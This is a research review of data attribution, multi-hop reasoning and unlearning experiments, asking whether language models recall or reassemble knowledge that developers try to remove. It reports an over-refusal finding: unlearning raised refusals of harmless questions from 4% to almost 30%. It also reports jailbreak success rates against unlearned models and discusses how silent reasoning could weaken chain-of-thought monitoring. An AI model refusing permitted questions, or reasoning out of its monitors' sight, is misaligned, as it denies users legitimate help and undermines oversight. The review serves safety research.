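*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four attribution methods with the results of 400 retraining runs of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. EK-FAC, the approximation that Ruis and colleagues used, scored 0.26 on a scale where 1 means that a method ranked the results perfectly and 0 means no relation. Two other methods scored 0.39 and 0.18.

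The fourth method, MAGIC, scored 0.98. It works backwards through the entire training run instead of examining only the finished model, so outsiders can't use it on pretraining if the developer released only the final model. They can use it on fine-tuning they do themselves.

A score of 0.26 is low, but such a method can still pick out relevant documents on average. Ruis and colleagues removed their method's highest-ranked documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

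Repetition is a harder problem because most of these methods estimate the effect of removing one document at a time and assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum. When many documents state the same fact, each can score near zero, as with counterfactual memorisation, so the sum may badly understate the effect of removing them all. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) confirms that redundancy makes attribution less accurate, and also reports that plain keyword search performs better than influence-style methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

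Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested more directly whether high-scoring text is the text that taught the model a fact. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and checked it on 3,221 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They used only facts whose two parts (here, Warsaw and Poland) appeared together in the data at least ten times. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts, as well as sentences that mentioned only one, unless its name was very common. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text.

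Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. That understates the effect, because the second model got some facts right that the first had missed, perhaps because deleted names no longer competed with the correct answers. Of the roughly 660 facts that the first model got right, the second got 261 wrong. It still got about 400 right, even though the sentences most likely to have taught them had been removed. Some of these were probably due to leakage, since the search could miss unusual ways of naming a person or place, and others could probably be predicted from related facts.

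Sindlinger and colleagues then examined the sentences with the highest influence scores for each fact that the second model had lost. With one method, only 19% of the top ten sentences per fact mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. Some of these sentences scored highly because the method's length adjustment gives extra weight to fragments, such as a place name followed by a date. But sentences that mention only one part can also be real evidence, because they help a model learn which names are likely answers.

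Other experiments also suggest that facts don't depend only on the sentences that state them. *Rewriting History* (2025) edited the text used in part of the models' training. Removing passages that named both parts of a fact weakened learning, but the models still scored between 31 and 67 points higher than always guessing the most common answer would. Only removing every mention of the people, places or things involved stopped the learning completely. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found much the same in Persian. With the sentences that named both parts of a fact removed, a recall score was 30.1%, compared with 24.1% for the English base model. Removing every sentence that mentioned the fact's subject lowered it to 24.4%.

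### What a developer could delete

If an answer depends on a few documents, deleting them from the training data should prevent it, as long as the developer also finds the near-copies. The experiments on facts suggest that such answers are less common than the results of Ruis and colleagues might imply, because a model can learn a fact from many sentences, none of which states it in full.

Even so, a filter can search for the subject of a fact. One question in the study by Ruis and colleagues is when the Beinecke Library opened. A developer could delete every document that mentions the library and lose little else. Deleting every document that mentions France would remove far more unrelated text. Sindlinger and colleagues left sentences about such common names in their data because removing them would have deleted a large share of it.

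A procedure isn't tied to one subject, which fits the point by Barez and colleagues that a general skill has no obvious set of source documents. The documents that help a model calculate a slope include algebra exercises and computer programs on many subjects. If a dangerous answer needs only common facts and a general method, there is no small set of documents to remove. If it also needs specialised facts, deleting everything on that subject could still block the answer, even though the model would keep the method.

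Whole documents can also be too large a unit for deletion. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that influence varies considerably among tokens in a document, and that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. Developers must then either lose useful material by deleting those documents or leave the unwanted text in the training data.

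### Tracing hazardous answers

Researchers have traced some harmful outputs to training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly perfect precision in finding the harmful examples behind a fine-tuned model's harmful response. *Concept Influence* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations. It traces the effect to a small number of examples, and removing them changed the model's behaviour.

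These cases are easier to trace than a dangerous technical answer, because fine-tuning sets are tiny compared with pretraining data. A model's willingness to give harmful answers is also different from the knowledge it would need to give a correct one.

Quirke and colleagues ran the closest public test involving knowledge. They fine-tuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on text that contained proxy knowledge about biosecurity. They then used MAGIC to estimate how much each token of that text had improved the model's performance on the biology part of WMDP. Retraining the model without the most influential tenth of the tokens raised its error on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random tenth was removed.

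The experiment shows that a good attribution method can find the parts of a text that contain proxy knowledge, which could make filters more precise. But the researchers supplied the relevant text themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could have put the answers together without it.

No public study appears to have used a capable model's full pretraining data to establish whether the model had memorised a hazardous answer or assembled it. Outsiders usually can't try, because the developers of the most capable models keep their training data private. Developers could run such a study, but publishing the details would risk directing readers to the most dangerous documents.

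## Experiments that teach a model the pieces and test for the whole

Outsiders can't search the training data of the most capable models, but they can train a model on facts they choose. In a typical experiment, researchers teach a model several facts, leave out a conclusion that follows from them, and then ask for that conclusion. If the model gives it more often than it would by guessing, it has put the answer together rather than recalled it.

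The results depend heavily on when and how the model has to combine the pieces. Models have inferred simple facts during training from thousands of scattered hints. They often fail to combine two stored facts without writing out the steps, even when they can recall both, and they usually do better when they can write them out.

### An unnamed city

In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues studied whether a model can infer a fact from hints scattered across its training documents, as a step towards finding out whether it could recover censored knowledge. In their main example, the identity of a city stands in for a censored fact. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on records of the distance or compass direction between a known city and a place with a meaningless label, such as "City 50337" for Paris. One record put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney, but none identified it as Paris.

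A single distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from another known city gives a second circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is right. In the experiment, the researchers added random errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to exact figures from its pretraining. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no record placed the city close to a familiar one. The model had to combine many records and connect the result to a place it had already learned about.

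Treutlein and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on 25,225 records about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The copies learned to estimate distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. They did worse on nearby cities, probably because the training records contained no short distances.

The researchers then asked the models questions unlike anything in the records, with no records in the prompt and no written reasoning. When asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time. When asked to pick a food that people commonly eat there, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%. The wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries. To answer the food question, a model has to get from the label to a country and then from the country to a food.

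### Functions, coins and odd sums

The city task is one of five with the same structure. A hidden value shapes all the training documents, but no document states it. The test questions look different from the documents, and a model can answer them reliably only if it has learned the hidden value. Treutlein and colleagues call this kind of inference inductive out-of-context reasoning.

In the function task, the hidden values are 19 arithmetic functions, each with a random six-letter name. Each training record shows only one input and its output, such as 19 and 6 for the function that divides by three and rounds down. After training, GPT-3.5 could often write out a function's definition, and it could also work backwards from an output to an input. It handled unusual functions such as x + 883, so it wasn't only choosing among familiar ones, but it did poorly on functions that both multiply and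 add. It was also weak at combining learned functions, beating the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one after another.

The baseline matters because a model might give the right answer only because it gives that answer for many functions. "Add 14", for example, is a plausible guess for any unknown function. Treutlein and colleagues therefore checked how often the model gave the same answer when they asked about a different function. A model that always named one of the 19 functions, regardless of which one the question was about, would be right one time in 19, or about 5%.

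The coin task tests whether a model can add up weak evidence. Each record reports flips of a named coin, and the model has to learn how often that coin lands heads. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers were not very accurate, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a consistently higher probability. These probabilities were enough to tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

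In the parity task, several variables each have a hidden value of 0 or 1, and each record shows only whether the sum of a few of them is odd or even. If A + B + C is odd, that record alone doesn't reveal the value of A. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3 gave similar results.

Models performed much worse when the hidden value had no name. Treutlein and colleagues chose two of five functions and showed models sets of three input-output pairs, each set produced by one of the two functions. They then asked the models to pick both functions from a list. The models beat the baseline but still did badly. This task may be closer to the problem of censored knowledge than the city task is, because hints in ordinary documents seldom share a label that links them.

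The researchers also tried putting the records in the prompt instead of training on them. Given up to 200 relevant records and not allowed to write out its reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the city, coin and parity tasks. They infer that the fine-tuned models had worked out the hidden values during training, rather than recalling the records and solving the problem when asked. Fine-tuning used thousands of records, so the comparison isn't quite even, but going from 10 to 200 records in the prompt made little or no difference.

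GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. The researchers left the function task out of this comparison to save money. On the city task, GPT-4 also estimated distances more accurately. On the other three, it predicted the training data no better than GPT-3.5 but was better at reporting the facts underlying that data. This suggests the ability may grow with scale, although the models may also differ in other ways that OpenAI has not published.

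Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way, because it would require much more complex inferences. Their results varied between runs and with the wording of the questions. They also gave the models thousands of hints about each hidden value and almost nothing else, whereas hints in pretraining data are scattered among unrelated text. The experiment is most relevant to a narrow filter that deletes explicit statements of a fact but leaves the surrounding text. A broad filter that removes most documents on a subject would also remove most of the hints.

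### Two facts and a missing name

A model can recombine knowledge by inferring a fact during training, or by latent two-hop reasoning when it is asked a question. For example, a model might learn from one document that Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry, and from another when Thierry was born. To answer when Zinedine's closest friend was born, the model has to retrieve the name Thierry, which isn't in the question, and then use it to retrieve the date.

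For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend, an enemy and six other facts such as a birthday and an employer. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies, so they knew exactly which facts had appeared together.

They divided the people into two groups, with everyone's friend and enemy in the same group as that person. For the exposed group, the training text could include sentences that joined two facts. For the held-out group, it only ever included single facts. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people, including questions that joined facts. They tested the models on the other quarter and on the held-out group. The results for the smallest model, with 124 million parameters,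 include these:

| What pretraining included | Exposed people: single facts | Exposed people: two joined facts | Held-out people: single facts | Held-out people: two joined facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts only | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Joined sentences that name the friend or enemy | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Joined sentences that leave the name out | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured records | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |

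Models that had learned nearly all the single facts could join almost none of them. Training on sentences that joined facts greatly improved answers to other questions about the people in those sentences, with a best score of 78% from a model similar in design to Llama 3. No version of the training raised the score above 2% for people who were left out of those sentences.

Some of the mixtures also made the models forget single facts about held-out people, which could explain part of the failure but not all of it. In one run of the Llama-style model, accuracy on those single facts was 99%, but accuracy on the joined questions was still 1%.

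Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general method for joining facts. Even for exposed people, accuracy on questions that joined three facts stayed at 1% or 2%. They tested models of up to 774 million parameters and found no improvement with size. They argue that much larger models would fail in the same way, because size can't make up for missing training examples. That is a large extrapolation from such small models, and they acknowledge that real documents might supply similar examples by mentioning related facts together.

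An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar result with models that had already been through ordinary pretraining. It fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on facts about invented people, such as one person's birth year and the fact that another was born in the same year. When asked for the other person's birth year, the model was right 5% of the time, the same as guessing among 20 possible years. Putting the two facts side by side in the training text raised this only to 6%. With the facts in the prompt, the model was right every time. Across six such tasks, it scored between 85% and 100% with the facts in the prompt and close to chance without them. The model could do the reasoning, but it couldn't apply it to facts stored in its parameters.

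Models can struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps, even when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens of web text. In one test, the prompts gave three people's birth years and paired three more people with the first three, for example by stating that Bob and Ann were born in the same year. The model then had to complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year. Choosing at random among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

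Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%. (A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models.) Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements. When the prompt stated a person's birth year directly, with no unrelated text, every model found it at least 99% of the time.

Llama 2 did much better with the facts in its prompt, but the version Hu and colleagues used was larger than the models Allen-Zhu tested straight after pretraining, and Meta had also trained it for conversation. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill, and recommends that developers put simple two-hop examples into pretraining data from an early stage. If they do, these failures may become less common.

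### Why known facts don't join up

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) traces the problem to what the upper layers learn. If a model has to say when Thierry was born, the lower layers can find the date, and the upper layers only have to turn it into the next token. If the question is about Zinedine's closest friend, the lower layers find Thierry. The upper layers then have to look up Thierry's date of birth, which they may never have learned to do.

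To test this explanation, the researchers trained an eight-layer model on artificial facts. Every fact appeared by itself, but only some also appeared in joined examples. After long training, the model could answer new joined questions if the fact it had to look up last had also been looked up last in a joined training example. In those cases, it often succeeded even if the fact it had to look up first had appeared only by itself. When the last fact had appeared only by itself, the model failed however long it was trained.

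Zhang and colleagues also found that the model had usually identified the linking item (Thierry in the example above) by the fifth layer. They replaced the model's internal representation of that item with one taken from a different fact about the same item. Late in training, the model still gave the right answer, so the lower layers were passing on a usable representation. For single facts, the layers above performed something close to a fixed linear conversion, which fits the idea that they had learned only to output finished answers.

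This would account for the results on invented people, because the birthdays of held-out people had never been the last step in a joined example. It may also explain why GPT-3.5 could name a typical food for a city identified only by a label, since facts about French food probably come up in many contexts in its pretraining data. If so, silent joining should be least reliable for obscure facts that appear only in isolation in a model's training data, and much dangerous technical knowledge may fit that description. None of these experiments tested this prediction directly.

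Zhang and colleagues repaired the failure in two ways. They gave the upper layers extra training in looking up facts from internal representations. They also built a looped transformer, which runs the same layers twice so that the second pass can look up a fact as the first does. Both greatly improved performance on the questions the original model could not answer.

In a different setting, looping alone was not enough. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested a standard transformer and two existing looped designs. None correctly answered more than 1.2% of questions whose linking item had never served as a link in training. All three also correctly answered fewer than a third of new questions about items that had served as links, so they may not have learned to join facts well. Zhang and Chen say a looped model can succeed if training includes many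 more joined examples for each single fact.

Their own models pass the linking item to the second loop in the form the network normally receives words. When the researchers trained them only to predict answers, two of the three versions answered nearly all the questions about new links. But developers train language models to predict every token, and with that training the gains didn't last. The most successful version's accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell, ending between 14% and 86% depending on the run, although the model could still recall both facts.

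Chain of thought also puts the linking item into text that the model can read. Once the model has written "Thierry", it only has to recall a single fact, the birthday. Allen-Zhu makes a similar point, citing earlier experiments in which models struggled with simple operations on stored knowledge unless they first wrote that knowledge down.

### How much writing helps

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, provide figures for real facts. They asked models questions such as when the author of a given book was born, and checked separately whether each model could name the author and give that author's birth year. They then calculated the compositionality gap, the share of joined questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it can answer both parts:

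gap = 1 − (questions with both parts and the joined answer right) / (questions with both parts right)

If a model can answer both parts of 80 questions and gets 60 of the joined questions right, its gap is 25%.

The researchers compared models that answer at once with models from the same developers that first reason for up to 2,000 tokens. On 400 questions drawn from four tasks, the gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini. It was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

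o4-mini failed little more than a third as often as GPT-4o, while the improvement for DeepSeek was modest. Models that write out their reasoning can therefore do much better, but the figures don't isolate the effect of writing, because the models in each pair also differ in other ways and OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its models to separate the causes.

Larger models also did better at silent answers. The gap fell from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion, though that model did no better than one with 70 billion. These results are far better than the 1% or 2% that Karmim and colleagues found for held-out people. Larger models may be better at joining facts, but their training data may also contain many joined examples, and sometimes the joined answer itself. For example, one task asks for the capital of the country where a park is located,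 and many web pages must mention both Mount Rainier National Park and Washington, D.C.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of such shortcuts in a small Llama model, using a technique that shows which words the model's internal state is closest to at each layer. When the model was asked for the opposite of an English word in Spanish, the English opposite appeared partway through. When it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, even when the answer was right. The technique may miss some intermediate steps, so this doesn't prove that the model skipped the director. But a correct answer about real facts, given without written reasoning, is weak evidence that the model joined them, so the experiments with invented people are useful even though they are artificial.

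Written reasoning doesn't help if a model can't retrieve the pieces. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to write out the relevant stored facts before answering. This helped it judge whether two people were born in the same year, which required recalling and comparing two birth years. But accuracy stayed at chance when the model had to recall which other person shared somebody's birth year.

It also matters who breaks the problem into steps. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave models two documents, often in different languages, and asked questions that needed both. In some cases a model answered each part correctly but got the joined question wrong. Telling it to think step by step helped only partly. Supplying the intermediate questions raised the average score on these cases from about 7% to 40%. A user who knows which intermediate questions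 to ask may therefore get answers that the model wouldn't reach by itself.

A test that requires an immediate answer will usually understate what a model can put together, which matters to a developer checking whether filtering or unlearning has worked. The difference grows with the length of the chain. If each join succeeded independently, three in a row would succeed about 13% of the time at GPT-4o's rate of 51%, and 55% of the time at o4-mini's rate of 82%. Real chains won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but a model could fail almost every question when it has to answer immediately and still reach many of the answers when it can reason in writing.

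### What changes with more capable models

A two-hop question is easier than a dangerous technical task in one important way, because it tells the model which facts to connect. A question about Zinedine's closest friend's birthday tells the model to identify the friend and then recall the birthday. A person trying to cause harm may have only a goal. The model then has to work out which of the things it has learned are relevant and in what order to use them. High scores on these tests would not show that a model can do that.

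The low scores may also be out of date. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that a model's performance without chain of thought is better when its base model (the model after pretraining) has lower perplexity, meaning it is less uncertain about the next token. Developers try to lower perplexity in every new generation, so reasoning without chain of thought may improve as a by-product.

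OpenAI also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and looping may be one of them. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If the report is right, a leading model already uses the general kind of design that fixed failed joins in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. General skill at silent reasoning isn't the same as joining two separately learned facts, so this evidence doesn't show how often current models fail to join them. But it makes the failures of small standard transformers a poor guide to what the latest models can do.

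If models could do more of their reasoning silently, testing them without chain of thought would be less misleading, because writing out the steps would help them less. But memorised and recombined outputs would also be harder to tell apart. When a model that needs to write out its steps gives a complex answer immediately, it has probably memorised the answer, whereas a model that can take several steps silently could have recombined it from pieces it learned.

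## Experiments that unlearn a fact and test whether it can be deduced

A model that can combine facts it has learned may be able to work out a fact that its developer has removed. To test this, researchers start with a model that can state a target fact and the facts that imply it. They make the model unlearn the target, then check whether the target still follows from the facts the model has kept.

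A model can often still deduce an unlearned fact from other facts it knows. Unlearning those supporting facts as well removes more of the ways to deduce it, but can also damage much of what the model knows about the same subject.

### Unlearning one fact in a family tree

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented family. A model has to unlearn that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but it retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone who gets these two facts from the model can deduce the unlearned one.

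Each fact in their experiment links two items by a relation, and a set of rules says which facts follow from which others. The rule in this case is

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

The rule gives the target when X is Camila, Y is Wyatt and Z is Xavier. It would sometimes fail in real families, because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage.

The deductive closure of a set of facts is the set itself plus everything that the rules can derive from it, in any number of steps. Let K be the facts that the model knew at the start, U the facts that it has lost, and R the rules. The closure of what remains is Ω(K∖U, R). The model has deeply unlearned a target k if

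k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

If the model has lost k but k is still in the closure, the unlearning is only superficial.

In the example, unlearning is superficial if the model loses only the target. For deep unlearning, it must also lose either the fact about Camila's husband or the fact about Wyatt's father, but not necessarily both. A deep unlearning set is minimal if restoring any one of the lost facts would bring the target back. The example has two minimal sets, one for each choice of the additional fact.

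More connections between the facts create more choices of which to unlearn. Suppose the model has also learned that Wyatt has a sister, Ana, and that Ana's mother is Camila. These two facts imply the target by a second route. The developer has to break both routes by unlearning one of the two facts in each, which makes four minimal sets. For more than half of the facts in their data, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets. Deeply unlearning a single fact could mean losing more than ten facts.

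The researchers invented 100 people, with 400 family facts, 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces, and 48 rules about family relationships. They fine-tuned four models on the facts, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Then they applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time.

They scored each result on coverage and retention. Coverage is the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, using whichever minimal set gives the highest figure. If that set has ten facts and the model has lost eight, coverage is 0.8. This standard is lenient, because the target still follows from the remaining facts whenever coverage is below 1. Retention is the share of the facts outside the minimal set used for coverage that the model still knows.

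Even so, no method reached 0.8 on both scores. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the target text less likely, retained the most other facts. With coverage of at least 0.8, it left Llama 2 7B with 77% of them on average. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts. Superficial unlearning, which removes only the target, was much easier, and gradient ascent could do it without a significant loss of other facts.

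The two larger models generally did better than the two smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts are related, which may help unlearning extend to the supporting facts, but they did not test this explanation.

The researchers applied the rules themselves to the facts that each model could still output, so the models didn't have to deduce anything. The scores therefore measure what a person could work out by questioning the model. Models this small might never have combined the facts on their own, but a user can ask for each fact separately.

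### Facts that only suggest the answer

Most real facts don't follow from others by a fixed rule, so Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, allowed for weaker evidence. For both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they chose 200 facts that the model had learned from among those in YAGO3-10, a public database built partly from Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts and recorded its confidence in each. They then gave these related facts to OpenAI's o4-mini, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the unlearned fact.

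In one case, unlearning removed a model's confidence that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and o4-mini could infer the unlearned fact from these. The inference is a good guess but not a proof, since the firm might have designed a different building for the same company.

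Wei and colleagues measured forgetting on a scale where 0 means unlearning had no effect and 1 means complete forgetting. Taking the supporting facts into account lowered the score by at least 20% in most settings, and by over 30% in more than half. Some of these drops are small in absolute terms because the method had removed almost nothing to begin with. One drop of 74% was from 0.027 to 0.007. But some higher scores fell too, including one from 0.690 to 0.585.

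The gap nearly closed when unlearning did a lot of damage. One method scored 0.963 on Qwen when the researchers looked only at the target, and 0.941 when they included the supporting facts. It had also changed the model's answers about roughly 39% of nearby facts unrelated to the target.

A test that counts only confident answers will miss any leak of the target that relies on facts the model holds with low confidence. Tests can also miss leaks through longer chains of facts. Wei and colleagues followed chains of up to three facts, and *GONE* also stops three steps from the target.

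The result depends on o4-mini's ratings. On 50 targets, these closely tracked the ratings of PhD students who saw the same facts. Where they disagreed, o4-mini sometimes found a deduction that the students had missed among dozens of facts, and sometimes missed one that they had found.

### Questions that depend on the forgotten fact

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, the unlearned model does the reasoning itself. Many of the paper's questions use the forgotten fact as an unstated intermediate step. In one example, the forgotten fact is that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the question asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France.

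Here the forgotten fact is a premise rather than the conclusion, so this doesn't test whether the model can deduce it. A model that answers "Europe" may still have the fact but no longer state it when asked directly, which would be suppression. Or it may have guessed from the man's French-sounding name.

The benchmark covers six kinds of reasoning, including following a chain of facts, eliminating alternatives and arguing backwards from a false consequence. The researchers tried six unlearning methods on three models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. How much a model seemed to forget depended heavily on the kind of question. On Llama 3.1 8B, one method reduced accuracy by 59% on direct questions and by 63.5% on questions that involve a chain of facts, but by only 27.6% on questions that require arguing backwards. Another method raised accuracy on these backwards questions by 44%.

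A developer who tests only direct questions and simple chains could therefore overestimate how much a model has forgotten. No method combined thorough forgetting with resistance to recovery and intact reasoning. On Llama, the method with the best forgetting score halved the model's performance on a general reasoning test.

### Cutting the supporting facts

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to stop an inference by removing one of its premises, with as little damage as possible. In their example, a model should unlearn that the Harry Potter characters Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. It can infer this again if it retains the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

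The method represents the model's knowledge as a network in which each person or thing is a point and each fact is a line between two points. A chain of facts that supports the target is a path from Ron to Ginny. A cut is a set of lines whose removal breaks every such path, and the minimum cut is the one with the lowest total confidence, where each line counts as much as the model's confidence in that fact. The method therefore removes facts with low confidence before those with high confidence.

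Suppose three paths each begin with a different fact but all end with the same one. The model has a confidence of 0.9 in the shared fact and 0.5 in each of the other three. The other three have a total confidence of 1.5, which is more than 0.9, so the minimum cut is the shared fact. If the model had a confidence of only 0.2 in each of the three, their total would be 0.6 and the method would remove them instead.

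A model's confidence in a fact is a rough guide to how useful the fact is, because confidence may be low for something users need and high for something trivial.

The researchers first find the paths by asking the model about one end of the target, following up the names in its answer, and continuing until they reach the other end. They also read possible names from the model's internal layers, including names that the answer left out. On Gemma 4 31B, adding this technique raised the share of targets with at least one usable path from 76% to 93%. A separate model checks that the facts on each path support the target.

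Wang and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B with 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. They compared three forget sets: the 100 targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact they had found (more than 600 facts in all), and the targets plus the minimum cut (about 235). The forgetting score measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting paths, with 1 meaning that it broke all of them. The score for nearby knowledge is the share of unrelated facts within three steps of the target on which the model's answer stayed the same. These are the results for one of the five unlearning methods they tried, which makes the forget set less likely while continuing to train on a retain set:

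| What the model unlearned | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby knowledge | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

On Gemma, unlearning all the supporting facts broke nearly every path but changed the model's answers to about four-fifths of the nearby questions. The minimum cut avoided most of that damage but left many paths usable. It was a much better compromise on Qwen. Unlearning the minimum cut produced more forgetting than unlearning the targets alone with all five methods on both models.

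A high forgetting score can also come from a broken model. With two simpler methods, unlearning all the supporting facts gave Gemma a perfect 1.000 for forgetting and zero for both nearby knowledge and reasoning. A broad test of general knowledge can miss severe damage to nearby knowledge. In the case where Gemma's nearby knowledge score fell to 0.196, its general knowledge score fell only from 0.760 to 0.748.

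Some of the benefit of the minimum cut comes from training on more examples. When the researchers enlarged Qwen's targets-only forget set to 236 examples, the size of the minimum-cut set, the model's forgetting score rose from 0.555 to 0.716. That is about half of the improvement in the table, and the rest comes from choosing the right facts.

The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average forgetting score across the five methods was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. One method's score fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may have missed more of the paths to the additional targets, and a cut is only certain to break the paths that the search has found. WMDP, by comparison, has thousands of questions, which cover only a sample of the knowledge a developer might want to remove.

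Family trees and novels are also unusually easy subjects for this kind of work. Kinship follows a small number of rules, the researchers had the complete text of the books, and a model that loses a few facts about the Weasleys is still useful for almost everything else. Laboratory knowledge includes quantities, conditions and procedures, which are hard to represent as a network of named things. Nobody has a complete map of it, and many of the supporting facts are ordinary science.

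Laboratory knowledge might be easier to unlearn in one respect, because a value that somebody had to measure may have very few supporting paths. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose the targets with the most supporting paths, and none of these studies tested measured values.

### When unlearning spreads to other answers

Unlearning can also affect more than the developer intended. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to unlearn harmful answers to 100 questions, then tested them on 100 different harmful questions. The models became much less likely to answer those too, which the researchers call a ripple effect.

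The researchers tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. With hand-written jailbreaks, Mistral gave harmful answers to the unseen questions 74% of the time without any defence, 27% after ordinary refusal training and less than 2% after their own unlearning method. The figures for Llama were 68%, 54% and less than 1%. An automated attack that keeps revising its prompts still succeeded 26% of the time on Mistral and 15% on Llama.

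After unlearning, the models kept most of their harmless knowledge of related subjects. The researchers wrote 100 harmless questions on subjects close to the harmful ones. Llama still gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%.

This need not contradict the experiments on deep unlearning, where removing a fact usually left the facts that imply it, because Zhang and colleagues measured whether a model gives a harmful answer, not whether it still has the knowledge to work one out. Much of their evidence points to suppression. After unlearning, stock openings such as "Here's a plan" became extremely unlikely in response to harmful requests, but the model still used similar openings for ordinary ones. For a question about business etiquette, the probability of the word "Here" fell only from 0.934 to 0.928. The model clearly still had the word but had learned not to use it in certain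 contexts.

The researchers also found that harmful answers on different subjects sit close together in the models' internal representations. Training could therefore act on harmful answers as a group without removing the particular facts behind each one. Their unlearning method also deliberately suppresses harmful answers by training the model to refuse. Some facts may have been removed too, because specific harmful details became much less likely, including details that were not in the training examples, but suppression alone could also have lowered their probability.

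It is good for users that related harmless knowledge survives, but the model therefore keeps many of the pieces it could assemble into a harmful answer. The ripple effect was also weaker for subtle harms such as bias, for requests that a model can satisfy in countless ways, and for requests whose harm depends on context.

Other results suggest that the 97% and 99% figures overstate what survives. The same unlearning method raised Llama's refusal rate from 4% to almost 30% on a separate set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. *RippleBench* (2025), a system for building tests of how unlearning affects related topics, cites earlier findings that removing hazardous biology knowledge makes models worse at ordinary biology.

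*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) searched automatically for harmless questions that an unlearned model could no longer answer. After unlearning with RMU, the model's scores on standard benchmarks changed only modestly, but the search found questions that it now answered with nonsense. On these, its average score fell from 7.7 to 1.0. Because the search targeted failures, that figure doesn't show how common they are.

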